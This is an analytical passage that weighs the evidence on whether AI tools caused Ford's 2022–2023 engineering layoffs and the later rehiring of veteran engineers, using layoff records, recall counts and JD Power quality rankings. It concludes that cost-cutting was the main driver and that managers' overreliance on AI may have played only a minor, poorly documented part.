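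In August 2022, executive chairman Bill Ford and chief executive Jim Farley announced the next cuts in an email to staff (Krisher 2022, *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs*). They wrote that the company's costs were uncompetitive, that they were "eliminating work" and simplifying departments, and that the company had to move resources towards connected and electric vehicles. The cuts included 2,000 salaried jobs, about 6% of Ford's 31,000 full-time salaried staff in the United States and Canada.

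The June 2023 layoffs affected engineers in both countries (The Verge, 2023). Ford had already told investors to expect charges of $1.5 billion to $2 billion that year, mostly for departing employees and settlements with suppliers. It told the Wall Street Journal that it was matching its staff to its business plans and staying competitive on cost (McIntyre, *Ford Fires People*). The Lightning cuts the next year affected factory workers (Sloan, 2024, *Ford is slashing two-thirds of employees at its F-150 Lightning plant*).

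By CNBC's count, Ford had about 36,000 US salaried staff in 2020 and 30,700 at the end of 2025. If the 31,000 in Krisher's article is a comparable figure, nearly all of the net fall happened before the August 2022 layoffs, and Ford has since hired about as many salaried people as it has lost. The comparison is only approximate, because the two counts may define salaried staff differently and the 31,000 includes Canada. Even so, AI is unlikely to have shrunk Ford's salaried workforce much overall since ChatGPT came out.

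The dates of the AI tools are less certain. A thinly sourced web article, *Ford introduces artificial intelligence for quality control*, reports that phone-camera inspection began at the Van Dyke plant in Michigan in April 2024. It says the plant installed about 40 oil pumps with faulty seals each month in 2023, and none after the cameras arrived. MENA TECH dates AiTriz to December 2024 and describes a second system, MAIVS, that checks phone pictures at more than 700 stations. The figure of 900 cameras comes from Galhotra's remarks on an October 2025 earnings call, which Tom's Guide quotes.

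### Running the tests

The table gives the result of each test for the engineering and other salaried cuts, and the reasons follow.

| Test | Claim about Ford | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Ford named AI as a reason for the cuts | Contradicted |
| Offshoring | Ford moved the engineers' work abroad | Unknown |
| EV programmes | Ford cut people because it was changing what it made | Supported for 2022, unknown for 2023 |
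| Budget | Ford cut people to save money | Supported |
| AI ability and use | AI was doing the engineers' work when they left | Contradicted for the cameras, unknown for design tools |
| Output and quality | AI kept the work up to standard without the veterans | Contradicted |

Ford cited cost or the move to electric vehicles as its reasons in 2022, and cost and business plans in 2023. Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence, and Ford could have left AI out. But in 2022 an executive had no AI explanation to hide. Farley had complained for months that Ford had too many people, and the email said so again.

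Some retellings use another remark of Farley's in place of a stated reason. According to The Next Web, he has predicted that AI will replace half of America's office staff. The Mary Sue's *Ford Is Quietly Rehiring Hundreds of Veteran Engineers* dates the forecast to June 2025, two years after the engineering layoffs. It concerned the whole country and can't explain what Ford did in 2022 or 2023, but it does suggest that Ford's leaders might plan future staffing around AI.

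There is little public evidence on whether Ford moved engineering work offshore. Ford's staff in India do some of the same kinds of work as its engineers in Michigan, so a transfer is possible. But their number seems to have changed little, and the August 2022 cuts also affected staff in India. The return of the veteran engineers is not evidence for or against offshoring.

The EV test gives a clearer answer for 2022. A Ford spokesman said that the cuts reached every part of the company, including its large group of combustion engineers. A month earlier, Farley had told investors, "We have skills that don't work anymore." Bloomberg had also reported in July that Ford might cut up to 8,000 jobs, including some in its combustion division (The Verge, 2022). Because the cuts reached the whole company, the shift to EVs explains only part of them. No public list shows which programmes lost engineers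 in June 2023, but McIntyre thought those layoffs might reach both the petrol and the electric side.

Ford's wish to spend less is the best documented of all the causes. In February 2023, Farley told investors that Ford needed 25% more engineers than its competitors to do the same work (Bove, 2023, *Ford's CEO is the new face of a more 'efficient' corporate America*). To match a rival with 100 engineers, Ford would have to cut 25 of its 125, or 20%. The August 2022 cuts had removed only about 6% of the salaried staff. By Farley's estimate, Ford therefore had reason to cut many more engineers even if AI had never existed. He added that he couldn't afford the inefficiency and that Ford had missed about $2 billion of profit in 2022 (Fortune, 2023).

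Farley blamed management for the waste. One of his examples, reported in the editorial *The Ford we didn't know* (2023), was a wiring harness in the electric Mustang Mach-E that was 1.6 kilometres longer than necessary. The extra wire weighed 70 pounds and cost the equivalent of $300 of battery per car. A company that describes its engineering this way is planning to reorganise it. Ford was also cutting office staff in 2019 and 2020, well before generative AI was on sale.

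The ability and use test needs more care because the coverage conflates two kinds of AI. Rogelberg describes the cameras as ordinary smartphones that check assembly, such as hose and electrical connections, and warn the operator when something is wrong. The veterans review designs before any part exists, which the cameras don't do. The earliest date for the AI inspection system is also ten months after the June 2023 layoffs. Creative Collaboration's *Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant road-tests a new strategy for quality* (2023) reports that by May 2023 the plant had taken on 300 more quality inspectors, along with engineers to trace defects to their causes. Workers there were already using a camera by then, so some camera checks may be older than 2024, but Ford added inspectors alongside them.

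Poon, by contrast, was describing a tool that takes in design requirements. Ford hasn't named it or said when it came into use, which teams had it or what they stopped doing as a result. General-purpose AI could not have taken over a brake specialist's design reviews in 2022. Conventional software that checks drawings against a list of rules could have done a small part of them, and Galhotra's phrase "automated quality systems" would also cover such software. Some of Ford's design automation may not be AI. Ford says its Parametric Solutions team used "advanced visual coding" to turn week-long projects into hour-long ones, which would reduce the labour needed per design without any AI model.

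The claim that AI fully replaced the veterans fails the output test, even if the tool was in use when they left. Poon, a Ford executive, said the AI did not produce a high-quality product by itself, and Ford now has people running the design reviews.

### Why the quality figures don't settle it

Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, compared with 53 for Stellantis and 27 for General Motors. That was almost twice the previous record of 77, which GM set in 2014. Noble, in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*, attributes part of the difference to about 40 repeats of earlier software recalls, which Ford reissued after an audit found that it had no reliable way to confirm that the new software was in the vehicles. Without them the total would be about 112, still a record. Ford had also doubled the size of its safety team over two years, and a bigger team finds more faults.

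Galhotra told Noble that when Ford began working on its quality problems, roughly equal shares came from design, manufacturing and suppliers. If so, the kind of design reviews the veterans run could have prevented about a third of the problems.

Recalls also come long after the work that caused them. In spring 2026 Ford had an open recall of 422,613 trucks and SUVs from the 2021 to 2023 model years because their windscreen wiper arms might break, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Ford Transformations in Leadership and Design This Week* (2026). Engineers would have settled the design of the oldest of these vehicles before the August 2022 cuts, so neither those cuts nor the later AI cameras can have caused a fault in that design. In February, Ford recalled nearly 4.4 million vehicles because a software fault could disable the lights and brakes on trailers, according to Bloomberg's *Ford Recalls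 4.4 Million Vehicles on Trailer Controller Flaw* (2026). That one fault accounts for about 40% of the 11 million vehicles Ford had recalled in 2026 by late June.

The quality problem is also older than the AI tools blamed for it. Farley told retired Ford engineering executives in late 2022 that fixing quality was his first priority and would take several years, according to Ford Authority (2022). The $4.8 billion annual recall bill dates from mid-2024, before AiTriz went into use.

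The return of Ford's veterans is an imperfect natural experiment, because quality improved across the industry at the same time. Ford rose from 10th among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2025 ranking to first in 2026. The study counts the problems that owners report in their first 90 days, and Ford's score fell from 193 problems per 100 vehicles to 152. The average across all brands also fell, from 192 to 175, according to JD Power (2026). Better cupholders were the largest single contributor to the industry's gain. Ford's improvement exceeded the industry's by 24 problems per 100 vehicles, and only that excess needs an explanation specific to Ford.

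Ford did much better than average, and something at the company must have changed. There are several candidates besides the veterans:

- Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one head in 2023.
- It replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas.
- It brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and credits this with a 30% fall in problems at launch.
- It rebuilt its software testing.

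Ford's infotainment did 11 points better than the industry average, nearly half of its 23-point overall lead. Hardware engineers reviewing blueprints contributed little to that result. The Next Web reports that Ford set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests that use AI. Ford was also adding cameras throughout the period. Its quality improved while it was using both more AI and more veterans, so the ranking can't separate their effects.

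A study of the first 90 days also can't detect a part that fails after four years. Ford rose from 22nd to 11th in Consumer Reports' ranking of brand reliability in 2025. But it was still below average in JD Power's survey of three-year-old cars that year, though Ford and Lincoln had improved more than any other brand. Better early scores may well mean fewer recalls later, as Galhotra expects, but he declined to say when recalls would fall.

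### Could AI still have played a part?

The most persuasive argument for an AI role is that managers' expectations of AI may have affected staffing. If Ford's managers believed that an AI system could hold the company's design knowledge, they would have had less reason to persuade a brake specialist to delay retirement, to pair her with a younger colleague or to fill her post after she left. The job would then have disappeared partly because of AI, even though AI never did the work and nobody was dismissed.

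Poon's remarks fit this account. He said that the neglect of experienced engineers went on "over prior years" and that Ford thought AI would be enough, and executives rarely claim mistakes they didn't make. Ford issued its milder statement about internal promotions only after a week of embarrassing headlines. The veterans also now train and reprogram the AI tools, which wouldn't make sense if AI and people were doing unrelated jobs.

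The argument against AI as the cause is that Ford's neglect of its veterans can be explained without it. The company offered early retirement in 2020 and told investors in 2023 that it had far too many engineers. Managers who believed that would have let specialists go whatever software they had. In Poon's account, the AI did badly because the veterans had already left, and he didn't claim that AI caused them to leave. Ford also began adding specialists around mid-2023, before the AI inspection systems whose dates are known, so the first of those specialists can't have been brought in to repair those systems' work.

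The second argument is much better documented than the first. There is no public evidence that Ford dismissed an engineer because AI had taken over the work, and the dates make this unlikely for 2022 and 2023. It is plausible that managers relied too much on AI and so did too little to keep or replace people who were leaving anyway. But the evidence for this is a few sentences from one press call, and nobody outside Ford can tell how many posts were affected.

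Ford could settle most of this from its own files. The most useful record would be a list of the 350 specialists showing which ones had worked at Ford before, when they left, and whether they retired, took a buyout, resigned or were laid off. If most of the former employees took the 2020 offer, AI had nothing to do with their departure. If a few dozen left in 2024 from a team that had just received the design tool, the headlines are partly right.

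Ford would also have to establish when it introduced that tool and which teams used it. Budget papers for the 2022 and 2023 cuts would show whether anyone had counted on savings from AI, and requests to fill vacant posts would show whether managers refused them because they expected an AI system. Records of who signed off each component, and in which country, before and after the cuts would show whether the work had moved abroad. Warranty claims, sorted by when each part was designed and whether a veteran, a younger engineer or an AI tool had checked it, would show whether quality fell where the veterans had left or where Ford had relied on AI.
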